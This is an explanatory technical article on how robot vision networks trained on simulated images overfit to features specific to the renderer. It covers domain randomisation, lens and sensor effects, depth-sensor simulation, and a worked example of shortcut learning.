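# Overfitting to simulated images: how agents learn features specific to the training renderer

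## Simulated training images and the gap to a real camera

Engineers often train a robot's network in a computer simulation and then run it on the physical machine, a practice known as sim-to-real transfer. If the robot uses a camera, the simulation has to produce images as well as physics, which it does with a renderer, a program that turns a description of a 3D scene into an image. A network trained on these images can come to depend on regularities that the renderer produces and a real camera does not. A network that overfits to simulated images in this way scores well in simulation, even on new simulated scenes, but does worse on the robot.

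Training in simulation is attractive mainly because it is cheaper and safer than training on real robots. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that collecting data on real robots ties up hardware and people and is hard to automate, while a modern simulator can run thousands of robots in parallel, faster than real time. Some skills also require failures, which do no physical damage in simulation. A drone that learns to avoid walls by trial and error, for example, has to hit some first. And because the simulator places every object in the scene, it can automatically label each image with exact positions.

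### How a policy learns from rendered images

A policy is the trained network that maps an agent's observations to its actions, such as a camera image to a motor command.

In imitation learning, the network sees an image from a demonstration and learns to reproduce the demonstrator's action. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that take images and an instruction and output robot actions. The demonstrations come from a simulator, and the loss is the absolute difference between the predicted and demonstrated joint commands over a short run of future steps.

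Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The simulator renders an image, the policy picks an action, and the simulator advances the physics, computes a reward and renders the next image. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards weighted less. The reward normally comes from the simulator's internal state, not the image. In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) rewarded a simulated drone for its distance from the nearest obstacle. The simulator could compute this distance exactly, but the drone's network had to infer it from pixels.

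In both cases one can write a training image as

x = R(s, ξ; φ)

Here R is the renderer and s is the state that matters for the task, such as the positions of a mug and the gripper. The randomised parameters ξ are the scene and camera properties that vary during training. Jin and colleagues, for example, vary the background, distracting objects, camera position, lighting and table height. The fixed renderer settings φ are the parts of image production that stay the same throughout training, typically the method for computing light, the number of light samples per pixel and the filter that cleans up the result. Whether a property belongs to ξ or φ depends on the training run. Camera position, for instance, is part of φ if the camera never moves, but part of ξ if it gets a random offset in each episode.

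Rabinovitz, Grupen and Tamar (2021) split the image in a similar way in *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization*. They write an observation as o(x, e), where x is the relevant properties and e the irrelevant ones, corresponding to s and ξ. Anything that never changes is part of the function o, where it is easy to overlook.

### An early case: ALVINN

Training on artificial images is older than deep learning. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a late-1980s network that steered a converted Chevrolet van along a road. The network had one hidden layer of 29 units and took a 30 × 32 pixel video image and a coarse laser range image as input. It was hard to collect enough varied pictures of real roads, and changing the camera's orientation would have meant collecting them again, so Pomerleau wrote a program to generate road images and trained the network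 on 1,200 of them, with varied viewpoints, lighting and noise. On new simulated roads, the network came within two units of the correct turn on a 45-unit scale about 90% of the time. It also drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the Carnegie Mellon campus at half a metre per second.

Pomerleau later reported, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, that differences between the synthetic and real images often led to poor driving. His only example is a network that was trained on gentle bends and drove poorly at a sharp one. A perfect renderer would not have prevented this mismatch in road shape, so ALVINN is evidence of trouble with synthetic images in general but only weak evidence of overfitting to a renderer. Pomerleau replaced the artificial roads with live camera images and trained the network to imitate a human driver,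 which took about five minutes of driving.

The first paper also reports that varying the road width in the training images changed the features the network learned. When all the training roads had the same width, the hidden units became templates for whole roads, but when the width varied, typical units responded to a single road edge.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation makes this kind of variation deliberate. For each training image or episode the simulator draws ξ from a distribution p(ξ), and training looks for network weights θ that minimise the expected loss

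L(θ) = E_ξ E_s [ ℓ( π_θ(R(s, ξ; φ)), y(s) ) ],  with ξ ∼ p(ξ)

where π_θ is the policy, y(s) the correct output for state s, and ℓ the penalty for a wrong one. For reinforcement learning, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, give the counterpart: maximise J(θ) = E_ξ[J(θ, ξ)], where J(θ, ξ) is the expected return in a simulator with parameters ξ. The usual aim is zero-shot transfer, which means running a policy trained only in simulation on the real system with no further training.

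The objective should discourage a network from using irrelevant properties such as wall colour, because the correct answer does not depend on them. Rabinovitz and colleagues prove a version of this for networks in which relevant and irrelevant properties enter as separate terms of a sum. The average loss is lowest at some setting of the irrelevant properties. A network that fixes the irrelevant term at its value for that setting, and absorbs this constant into its bias, achieves the same lowest loss at every setting. So at least one optimal network ignores the irrelevant properties. Rabinovitz and colleagues concede that the separability assumption is idealistic, and the proof shows that such a network exists but does not show that training will find it. The proof also covers only properties that vary, so it does not apply to φ.

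The step from simulation to reality needs a further assumption. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, hoped that with enough variety "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation". Jin and colleagues stated the same idea as supp(p_real) ⊆ supp(p_DR), meaning that every image the real camera can deliver is one that the randomised simulator can draw. In the notation above, for each real image of a state s there must be some ξ in the range of p(ξ) for which R(s, ξ; φ) is that image. Taken literally, this condition requires a pixel-by-pixel match. In practice people rely on the looser assumption that the real images are close enough to the randomised range for the network to treat them alike, but the objective does not guarantee this.

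*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) models the simulator as a set of environments and assumes coverage, meaning that the real environment is in the set. It then bounds how much reward the randomised policy loses, over a task of H steps, compared with the best possible policy for the real world. The worst possible loss grows in proportion to H, but under the paper's conditions the loss grows at most like log³ H if the set is finite and its members are distinguishable, and roughly like √H in more general cases. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) makes the same coverage assumption. But the environments in Chen and colleagues' set differ in their dynamics, and their agent observes the state directly. Their model has no renderer, so the bounds are not evidence that rendered images cover real ones.

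Even if p(ξ) did cover realistic-looking scenes, that would not be enough, because the objective is an average over all draws. If such scenes make up 1% of the draws, the average loss can be 0.01 while the loss on every one of them is 1. Widening p(ξ) makes it more likely to include scenes that resemble reality, but it can also reduce their share of training.

### The first demonstrations with randomised images

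Randomised simulation goes back at least to the 1990s, when Jakobi and co-workers added random noise to simulated sensors and actuators, according to Muratore and colleagues. Two studies, from 2016 and 2017, established it for camera images and deep networks.

Sadeghi and Levine trained a quadrotor in simulation to fly through corridors using single colour images. They modelled twelve hallway layouts, used nine for training, and randomised the wall textures, lights and furniture. The network divided each image into a 41 × 41 grid and estimated how well the flight would go if the drone flew towards each cell. In one university building, the real drone had 6 collisions over 164 metres. A comparison network, also trained in simulation but only to predict whether the next metre was free, had 13 over 162 metres. In a second building, with narrower, glossier corridors and stronger air currents,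 the first network had 4 collisions over 55 metres and the comparison network had 7 over 53. The training transferred to a real camera, but the flight was far from reliable. On another flight, the drone crashed into a reflective glass door, a kind of object absent from the training scenes.

*CAD2RL* is subtitled "Real Single-Image Flight without a Single Real Image", although according to Tobin and colleagues, the network was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before any training on renderings.

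Tobin and colleagues trained a detector on simulated images to find the coordinates of an object on a table from one webcam image. Ordinary motion-planning software then planned the robot's movements. They rendered the training images with the physics simulator MuJoCo's plain built-in renderer and randomised the textures (flat colours, gradients and checker patterns), the lights, the camera position and field of view, and up to ten distracting objects. On 480 real images of eight geometric shapes, the average error was about 1.5 cm. A robot using two of the detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. With enough training images, networks that started from random weights did nearly as well as networks pretrained on photographs.

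Their ablations give some indication of how much the range of ξ matters. Accuracy fell markedly with fewer than 1,000 distinct sets of textures. Removing distracting objects from the training scenes raised the error on real scenes with such objects from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm. Random pixel noise made almost no difference to accuracy.

### Overfitting to scenes and overfitting to the renderer

The same detectors had an error of 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images, a third or less of their error on real ones. Tobin and colleagues call this overfitting, and add in a footnote that it is subtler than the usual kind. They held back some simulated images to check that the network was not memorising its training set. This check could not measure the effect of the difference between simulated and real images, and they had no other check because they assumed no access to real data during training.

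It helps to write down two separate quantities:

- scene gap = loss on fresh scenes from the same renderer − loss on the training scenes
- renderer gap = loss on camera images − loss on rendered images of the same scenes

Ordinary overfitting shows up in the scene gap. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence the output, showed that the agents depended heavily on the timer in the corner of the screen. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the target score in training. Covering the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. New levels can expose this fault because a timer reading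 that coincides with the right moment to jump in one level doesn't predict when to jump in the next.

Now suppose the misleading cue comes from φ. Every new scene from the same renderer also contains the cue, which predicts the right answer as it did in training. The scene gap can then be close to zero while the renderer gap is large. Testing on ten times as many new scenes, or with new random seeds, doesn't reveal the renderer gap, since every new image has the same φ.

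The second definition specifies images "of the same scenes" because comparing simulated and real scores on different scenes would also measure differences in content, such as the sharp bends that ALVINN could not handle. Tobin and colleagues did not match the scenes in their simulated and real images, and they measured the true positions of the real objects by lining them up with a grid on the table. Some of the extra centimetre may therefore come from scene differences or measurement error, which their experiment does not separate from the effect of the renderer.

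### The visual gap and the dynamics gap

A robot can also fail for reasons unrelated to its camera. The visual gap is the difference between simulated and real images of the same scene. The dynamics gap is the difference between simulated and real motion, contact and friction. Aljalbout and colleagues define both as average divergences:

- dynamics gap = E_{s,a} [ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]
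- perception gap = E_s [ D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) ) ]

T gives the distribution of the next state after action a in state s, O gives the distribution of sensor readings in state s, and D measures how far apart two distributions are. The visual gap is the camera's share of the perception gap. The gaps in T and O are properties of the simulator and the world. The performance gap, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, also depends on the policy π, so a policy that is robust to the differences can transfer well even when the gaps in T and O remain.

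Agents also overfit to the simulator's physics. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a "simulation optimization bias", in which the optimiser exploits errors in the physics model and learns behaviour that could damage the real robot. For example, an agent trained in a simulator that underestimates friction may learn motor commands too weak to move the real robot. When a robot misses its target, it is hard to tell by watching whether it misread the image or its arm moved differently than in simulation.

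Tests on still images separate the visual gap from the gap in dynamics. Tobin and colleagues' detector learned nothing about motion, so simulated dynamics cannot explain its errors on webcam pictures. Sadeghi and Levine's flights involved both gaps, including the effects of air currents. To compare training images, they recorded 620 real corridor images with a depth camera and tested how well networks trained on different renderings marked the free space in them. Randomised textures and lights worked better than fixed ones on the same nine hallways, which is a fairly clean result. The randomised images also worked better than a reconstruction with photographic textures from one of the two buildings where the test images were taken. This result is harder to interpret because the reconstruction was more realistic but also less varied, since it covered a single environment.

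A moving robot's next view depends on its last action, which still images don't capture. A small perception error can therefore lead the robot to a viewpoint where the next error is larger. A detector that is off by a centimetre on average may be accurate enough for a single planned grasp but not for a policy that acts on every frame.

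## How rendered images differ from camera images

Renderers and cameras produce images by different steps, and most of these steps leave a trace in the image. Some renderer artefacts are visible additions, such as stair-stepped edges. Rendered images can also lack the blur and noise that real cameras always add, so a network may learn to rely on perfectly crisp, noise-free outlines that are missing from the robot's camera images.

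Randomisation usually varies the scene's contents and the camera's position, so most of the steps below fall under the fixed renderer settings φ.

### Geometry and materials

A renderer starts from a mesh, a surface made of flat triangles, so curved objects get slightly polygonal outlines. Every copy of an object also has the same shape, without dents or wear. Meshes made by photogrammetry, in which software reconstructs a textured mesh from overlapping photographs, often have holes or bumps where the object is shiny, dark or featureless. The photographs also record the light in the room, so shadows and highlights are "baked" into the texture and stay there however the simulated lights move. Randomisation usually moves or recolours a mesh without changing its shape, so the same flaws recur throughout training.

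Sudhakar, Hanzelka and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Sim2Real Gap using Digital Twins*, measured how such flaws affect an object detector trained on the rendered images. They took about 100 photographs of each of several household objects on a table under controlled lights, then rebuilt the table, room and lighting in a renderer. They added one flaw at a time to the clean 3D models and rendered 1,000 images per object for each version. They fine-tuned a detector pretrained on photographs ten times on each version, without augmentation. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds the right objects and draws tight boxes around them.

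A model trained on the clean renderings scored 81.9 on the matching photographs, while one trained on real photographs from the same setting scored 87.6. The other two test sets are public collections, one of single objects in ordinary surroundings and one of several objects that partly hide each other.

| Training images | Matching photographs | Single objects, ordinary surroundings | Several objects per frame |
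|---|---|---|---|
| Clean models | 81.9 | 67.2 | 37.8 |
| Light at 10% intensity | 81.1 | 66.4 | 38.2 |
| Holes, level 3 | 80.0 | 55.2 | 27.4 |
| Baked-in lighting | 72.9 | 62.7 | 33.6 |
| Texture blur, level 3 | 71.0 | 44.9 | 28.0 |
| Mesh noise, level 3 | 65.7 | 20.3 | 18.9 |

*Exploring the Sim2Real Gap using Digital Twins* reports in its supplementary materials that mesh noise caused the largest drop in performance and ambient light the smallest, averaged over severity levels, on all three test sets. Dimming the light scales all pixel values down together, which networks can normalise away fairly easily. The ranking depends on how strong the artists made each flaw, though, because no common scale equates "level 3" mesh noise with light at 10%.

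The scores for some objects fell much further than the averages. With the worst mesh noise, the score for a pitcher fell from 90.4 to 4.7. Attention maps showed that networks trained on clean models used the pitcher's handle to recognise it, while the network trained on noisy meshes attended only to the top. With baked-in lighting, the score for a pudding box fell from 83.8 to 4.8.

When half the training images came from clean models and half from the noisiest ones, the scores recovered to 82.2, 63.5 and 35.5. One explanation is that the flaw had moved from φ to ξ and the network learned to ignore it. But the many clean models in the mixture may have been enough by themselves to raise the scores.

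Besides a shape, each simulated object has a material, a rule for how much light its surface scatters in each direction. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Close the Optical Sensing Domain Gap by Physics-Grounded Active Stereo Sensor Simulation*, observe that almost all earlier robotics work with textured 3D models assumed a simple matte material and did not set the other parameters carefully. With those settings, glass and polished metal look like painted plastic. Randomising textures changes a surface's colour, but its roughness, metallic sheen and transparency stay fixed unless the engineer varies them too.

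### Light transport, sampling and edges

Renderers compute how light reaches the camera in two main ways. Rasterisation projects each triangle in the scene onto the image and shades it from a list of light sources. It is fast but mainly handles light that travels straight from a light source to a surface. Soft shadows, mirror reflections and the coloured glow that a red wall casts on a white floor need extra techniques or are missing. Ray tracing produces these effects by following light paths from the camera through the scene to the light sources, which takes more computation. Randomising the lights changes their position, number and brightness, but not which effects the renderer can produce.

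Networks adapt to the lighting method used to render their training images. In *What Makes Good Synthetic Training Data for Learning Disparity and Optical Flow*, Mayer, Ilg and colleagues (2018) rendered the same moving objects with no lighting, with fixed shading painted onto each object, and with ray-traced shadows and highlights. They trained a separate network on each version to estimate how far every pixel moves between two frames. The network trained without lighting had an average error of 2.71 pixels on unlit images and 2.93 on ray-traced ones. The network trained on ray-traced images had an average error of 2.94 pixels on unlit images and 2.74 on ray-traced ones. The differences are small, and all the test images were rendered, so the experiment did not test whether more realistic lighting helps on camera images.

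Ray tracing also produces grain, because the renderer estimates each pixel by averaging randomly sampled light paths. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of paths, so halving the grain takes four times as many. Zhang and colleagues' renderer produced about 25 images a second with 128 samples per pixel and 141 with 2, both including a denoiser. The higher speed is a reason to use few samples when training needs millions of images. The denoiser is a neural network that smooths the grain but can also remove fine texture. Both the leftover grain and the smoothing differ from camera noise, and engineers normally choose the sample count and the denoiser once for a whole training run.

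A camera pixel gathers light over its whole area, but a renderer that samples only the pixel's centre turns every slanted edge into a staircase. Anti-aliasing reduces this effect by averaging several samples within the pixel or by smoothing the edges afterwards. It typically produces edge transitions about one pixel wide everywhere in the image, regardless of the object's distance or position. In an image from a real lens, the width varies with both. The usual randomisation doesn't vary the anti-aliasing filter.

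### Lens, sensor and in-camera processing

A basic renderer treats the camera as a pinhole, a single point through which all light passes, so everything is in focus. A real lens blurs objects that are too near or too far. It also makes straight lines look curved, especially if it is a wide-angle lens, and the software that straightens them stretches and blurs the corners of the image. Because the lens bends each colour of light by a slightly different amount, edges between light and dark areas get coloured fringes. Objects that move while the shutter is open smear along their path. Varying the simulated camera's position or field of view does not add any of these effects.

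Mayer and colleagues tested lens effects on a stereo task. The network had to estimate disparity, the sideways shift of each point between the left and right images, which can be used to calculate distance. They took a large set of clean renderings and added the corner blur, general blur and strong contrast they saw in one commercial stereo camera. A network trained on the degraded images gave finer detail on that camera's pictures than one trained on the clean images, especially near the borders, where the lens blur is strongest. It also made more sensible guesses in areas that only one of the two lenses could see. They compared the results by eye because they had no true distances for these pictures.

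Behind the lens, each pixel counts light for a limited time. Areas that are too bright saturate to white, and very dark areas fall into a few indistinguishable levels. Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data*, model the response as

g(u) = 255 / (1 + e^(−A·u))

where u is the incoming light on a suitable scale and A sets the contrast. To re-expose a finished image I, they compute g(g⁻¹(I) + Δu). A positive Δu brightens the image and pushes the highlights towards white. Randomised lamps change u, but usually not the camera's response g or the exposure rule by which a real camera reacts to the scene.

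Most colour sensors measure only one colour per pixel, through a mosaic of red, green and blue filters called a Bayer pattern. Software fills in the other two values from neighbouring pixels (demosaicing), which leaves false colours and zipper-like patterns along sharp edges. A renderer computes all three colours directly. Mayer and colleagues passed their renderings through a simulated Bayer sensor and fine-tuned a stereo network on the result. The network's score on KITTI 2015, a set of real driving scenes, improved by 5%. Its output changed mostly along object outlines, where the laser measurements used as ground truth have gaps, so the score may understate the effect.

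Noise enters at the sensor too. Carlson and colleagues write it as

I_noisy = I + η_P(I) + η_G

where η_P comes from the random arrival of light and grows with brightness, and η_G comes from the electronics and does not. Demosaicing then spreads each pixel's error to its neighbours. The usual way to add noise in training, an independent random number for every pixel and colour, matches neither property.

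Finally, the camera corrects the colours for the lighting, applies a tone curve, and sharpens and compresses the image. Sharpening draws thin bright and dark lines along edges, and JPEG compression leaves faint blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. Camera manufacturers generally keep the details of this processing secret. A renderer usually applies one fixed tone curve and no sharpening or compression. According to *Graphics2RAW* (2023), rendered images also lack the sensor-specific colours and the colour cast that raw camera data has before correction.

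Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Generalization*, could vary such settings one at a time because they simulated the camera as well as the scene. Their software ray-traces the light in city streets, passes it through a model of a wide-angle lens and converts it into the output of a particular automotive sensor. They trained a car detector on images from one version of the camera and tested it on images from other versions. They scored the detector by average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, and repeated runs differed by about 0.01.

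Changing the colour filter barely mattered, and two sensible ways of setting the exposure were almost interchangeable. Bit depth, which sets the number of brightness levels, mattered much more. With a monochrome sensor, detectors trained and tested at the same bit depth scored 0.79, but one trained on 8-bit images scored 0.62 on 10-bit images, and one trained on 10-bit images scored 0.72 on 8-bit images. Some of this may come simply from the range of the numbers, since 8-bit values stop at 255 and 10-bit values at 1,023. Detectors also transferred poorly between tone curves, which raised the sensor values to some power, when the exponents in training and testing differed by more than 0.1. The test images were simulated, but only the camera changed, so content cannot explain these drops.

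Liu and colleagues also compared whole datasets, and found that detectors transferred from simulated to real images about as well as they did between real datasets. On KITTI photographs, detectors trained on two other real driving datasets scored 0.67 and 0.65, and the detector trained on the simulated camera scored 0.62. A detector trained on KITTI scored 0.90 on KITTI but only 0.25 on one of the other real datasets. Scenes and labelling rules also vary between these datasets (KITTI leaves out cars less than 25 pixels high), so camera differences explain only part of the variation in scores. Detectors trained on two older synthetic datasets, one rasterised and one ray-traced, did worse on KITTI, at 0.31 and 0.39, but the streets in those datasets differ too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rendering method.

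### Adding camera effects to rendered images

If missing camera flaws are part of the visual gap, adding them to the training images should help. Rozantsev, Lepetit and Fua ran an early test of this in *On Rendering Synthetic Images for Training an Object Detector* (2014). They pasted a rough 3D model of a drone onto real backgrounds, softened its outline, added motion blur and noise, and adjusted how its surface reflected light. For each of a small set of real pictures, an optimiser searched for the settings that best reproduced it, and they reused these settings to make thousands more images. They trained a detector on real and synthetic images together and tested it on footage that one drone took of another.

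The importance of each effect depended on the detector. An AdaBoost detector using hand-designed edge features scored 0.92 with all the effects and 0.71 without motion blur, which was worse than the 0.80 it scored with no synthetic images. A small convolutional network scored 0.89 with or without motion blur. Replacing the fitted settings with random ones from the same range lowered the AdaBoost detector's score by 0.10 and the network's by only 0.02.

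Carlson and colleagues took two synthetic driving datasets, Virtual KITTI and images from the video game Grand Theft Auto, and added a processed copy of every image. The processing applied coloured fringes, blur, changed exposure, sensor noise and a colour shift, all with random settings and in the order a camera would produce them. They then trained a standard detector on the originals and copies and tested how well it found cars in 1,480 real KITTI images. With about 21,000 original images, adding the copies raised average precision (out of 100) from 58.3 to 62.5 for Virtual KITTI and from 49.8 to 55.9 for the game. A detector trained on only 2,975 game images and their copies scored 51.2, above the 49.8 from all 21,000 originals, so the gain was not simply due to the larger number of images.

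Carlson and colleagues also tried each effect alone on sets of 2,975 images:

| Effect added | Gain, Virtual KITTI | Gain, Grand Theft Auto |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured fringes | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| Blur | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Sensor noise | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Colour shift | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Exposure | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| All five together | 7.3 | 4.4 |

The gains for Virtual KITTI from adding each effect alone sum to about 22 points, three times the gain from adding all five together. The effects evidently overlap, perhaps because several of them soften the same crisp edges, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap each missing effect causes. Ordinary random noise, independent for every pixel, did less well. On the full datasets, it lowered the score for Virtual KITTI by 1.3 points and raised the score for the game by 2.2. Tobin and colleagues had also found that pixel noise made almost no difference.

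Some of the gain is unrelated to renderers. When Carlson and colleagues added the same effects to real training photographs, which already contain a camera's traces, the score on KITTI still rose, from 79.1 to 81.9 when the photographs came from KITTI and from 62.7 to 64.9 when they came from other cities. Two or three points may therefore be the usual benefit of more varied training images. Carlson and colleagues also used detection results to choose the ranges for the effects, keeping those that gave the best scores and still looked realistic.

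All these experiments measured detection or low-level vision with networks that are between three and twelve years old. They show that image formation alone can change a network's output, but the drops may not be the same size for the large pretrained models that control many robots today.

### Simulated and real depth

Some robots use a depth camera, which records the distance to the surface at each pixel. Simulated depth maps differ from real ones, even though depth has no colour to match and depends less on room lighting. A renderer has the exact distance to every surface, so it can output a complete map with sharp edges. Real depth maps have holes, smeared outlines and large errors on shiny or transparent objects.

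The reason lies in how the sensor works. In a common design, active stereo, a projector casts a pattern of infrared dots onto the scene and two infrared cameras record it from slightly different positions. Software finds the same patch of dots in both images and computes the distance

z = f·b / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, b the spacing between the cameras and d the disparity. A small matching error δd shifts the distance by about z²·δd / (f·b), so noise grows with the square of the distance. Polished metal reflects the dots away from the cameras and glass lets them through, which leaves nothing reliable to match. At the edge of an object, one camera sees background that is hidden from the other, and a patch that straddles the edge mixes two distances.

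Zhang and colleagues simulated this whole process. They first aligned real objects with rendered ones to within 2 mm and searched for the material settings that best reproduced the camera's visible and infrared images. Their ray tracer then projects the dot pattern into the scene and renders the two infrared images, to which they add laser speckle and electronic noise measured on a real sensor. A stereo-matching program of the kind real sensors use computes the depth. It discards any match that is not clearly better than the second-best candidate, or that differs between the left and right images. As a result, holes appear on shiny and transparent objects without being added by hand. They report that vision networks and grasping policies trained on this depth worked on real objects without further training. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Close the Sim2real Gap via Physically-based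 Structured Light Synthetic Data Simulation*, took a similar physical approach to cameras that project coded patterns.

Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026), in *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, separately measured noise and holes (pixels with no reading) on a depth camera on a real robot's wrist. At the working distance of their simulated robot, the noise was only 0.19 mm, but 16% of the pixels were holes. They then trained imitation policies to pick up a cube in simulation, using three image encoders, with eight training runs per encoder and 200 test episodes per run.

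Adding depth with realistic noise but no holes (missing readings) raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points over colour images alone. The gain was still 6 to 11 points at twenty times the measured noise. With holes at the measured rate, the gain was between −1 and +2 points, and the policies had largely stopped using depth. Policies trained on complete depth lost performance when holes appeared only at test time, and sometimes did worse than policies without any depth input. An engineer who trains on a simulator's clean depth and then installs a real sensor risks the same loss. Rasool and colleagues placed the holes at random in square blocks, but real holes cluster on particular surfaces and edges, so results on a real robot could be better or worse.

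### Cameras in recent simulation work

Simulated images still often lack camera flaws unless researchers add them. Rasool and colleagues used the simulator ManiSkill3, which supplied exact depth, and added noise and holes to the depth images themselves. They did not apply a comparable sensor model to the colour images. In 2026, Jin and colleagues randomised five properties of the scene and viewpoint, but none of the lens or sensor.

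Some recent work learns the flaws of depth sensors from data instead of simulating the physics. *RealD²iff* (2025) trains a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on pairs of clean and noisy depth maps from public datasets, and uses it to make simulated depth look like a real sensor's. *DiffuDepGrasp* (2025) also generates sensor noise with a diffusion model, but transfers the noise onto the simulator's exact geometry. In tests on a real robot, training with this method led to successful grasps 97.5% of the time for familiar objects and 93.8% for new ones. Training directly on the generated depth maps, which can contain geometric errors, led to success rates of 58.5% and 57.5%.

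## Why training favours features that only the renderer produces

A renderer artefact does harm only if a network learns to depend on it. Training makes this likely because the loss measures only whether the output is correct, not which part of the image the network used to produce it.

Suppose a robot has to pick up a mug by its handle, and the mug's 3D model comes from photographs taken under a ceiling lamp. The model's texture includes the lamp's reflection, a bright spot just left of the handle. The spot is at the same place on the mug in every training image, so it reveals the mug's orientation even when the handle is hard to see. On a real mug, the reflection moves when the lamp or the camera moves. A network that relies on the spot does well in simulation, but the real robot reaches for the wrong place.

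Whether randomisation prevents this depends on what it varies. Any feature that a network computes from a training image has the form

z = f(R(s, ξ; φ))

If z changes with ξ, as wall colour does, two training images can have the same state s and correct output but different values of z, so training discourages the agent from relying on z.

If z depends only on s and φ, it is in effect a function of s alone, because φ never changes. Nothing in the training data then separates z from a real property of the mug. Relying on z never raises the loss, and ignoring it raises the loss if z predicts the correct output better than the genuine cues do. The spot on the mug is such a feature as long as the randomisation moves the simulated lamps but keeps the mug's texture. A feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not where the system is used is called a shortcut.

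Aljalbout and colleagues likewise warn that, in simulators generally, a policy can score very well by exploiting modelling errors and corner cases. The argument also applies to photographs, since a dataset from one real camera has its own fixed φ.

Some fixed settings, however, can't act as cues. A tone curve that is the same in every image, for example, carries no information about the state. The network may still tune its filters to that curve and do worse under another one, so a drop in performance after a change in φ doesn't prove that the network was using a shortcut.

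### A worked example

A small calculation shows how strongly training can favour an artefact. Let y be the mug's orientation, measured from its average and scaled to have variance 1. The predictor sees two features:

- a, the apparent position of the handle, which equals y plus noise of variance 1, both in simulation and in reality
- b, the position of the bright spot, which equals y plus noise of variance 0.01 in simulation, but in reality has variance 1.01 and is unrelated to y

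The noise terms are independent of each other and of y. The best linear predictor then weights each feature by the inverse of its noise variance, divided by the sum of these inverses and the inverse variance of y. In simulation the sum is 1 + 1 + 100 = 102, so

prediction = (1/102)·a + (100/102)·b

The mean squared error in simulation is 1/102, or about 0.01. In reality b no longer follows y, and the error is

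(101/102)² + (1/102)² + (100/102)² × 1.01 ≈ 1.95

Always guessing the average orientation would give an error of 1.0. The predictor that is nearly perfect in simulation has almost twice that error in reality, even though the handle was available as a cue all along and using it alone would give an error of 0.5.

Now suppose the training images randomise the position of the spot, which adds noise to b:

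| Noise variance of b in training | Weight on a | Weight on b | Error in simulation | Error in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The error in reality falls as the error in simulation rises, so an engineer who could see only the simulated scores would choose the first row, which is the worst for the robot. A little randomisation is not enough, because the predictor does worse in reality than a constant guess until the noise variance of b reaches about 0.37, 37 times its original value.

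Randomising anything unrelated to a and b has no effect. If the wall colour varies independently of y, the best predictor gives it a weight of zero and leaves the weights on a and b unchanged. Randomisation that makes the genuine cue harder to read slightly increases the error in reality. For example, if distracting objects often hide the handle during training and raise the noise in a to 9, the error rises from 1.95 to 1.99.

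Longer training can also increase the error in reality. If gradient descent starts with both weights at zero and takes small steps, the error in reality first drops from 1.0 to about 0.73, because both weights are growing and a is useful. It then rises towards 1.95 as the weight shifts from a to b. The error in simulation falls throughout, so it can't be used to decide when to stop.

A real network is not linear, which makes the problem harder in one respect. If 1% of the training images have the very noisy spot and the rest have the clean one, the average noise variance of b is about 1, and the linear predictor cuts its weight on b to a third. A nonlinear network might learn to recognise the noisy images and still rely on the spot in the other 99%. It may also overfit to the randomised images, as Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues found in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained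 with Domain Randomisation* (2019).

### Jakobi's minimal simulations

The idea of randomising whatever an agent should not rely on is older than deep learning. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) is about robot controllers that a program evolves by testing many candidates and breeding from the best scorers. Testing on real robots was slow. In one experiment Jakobi cites, it took 65 hours to evolve a controller that kept a small wheeled robot from bumping into things.

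The usual alternative was to simulate the robot and its surroundings as accurately as possible. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey had built such a simulation in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, with parameters measured on the robot. Critics objected that such simulations would become too slow, or take too long to design, as the tasks grew harder. Jakobi answered that a simulation needs to be accurate only in the aspects that the controller uses.

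Jakobi called the interactions between robot and world that the designer chooses to model the "base set". It might include how an infrared sensor responds to a nearby object. A simulation also needs many other details to run, which Jakobi called "implementation aspects", and the designer fills these in with arbitrary values. A controller that comes to depend on one of them will probably fail on the real robot.

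His remedy was to vary every implementation aspect at random from trial to trial and to score each controller over several trials. A controller that depends on an unreliable aspect then behaves unreliably and loses to controllers that use only the base set. Aspects in the base set should also vary, so that controllers learn to tolerate small modelling errors, but if they vary too much, no reliable controller evolves.

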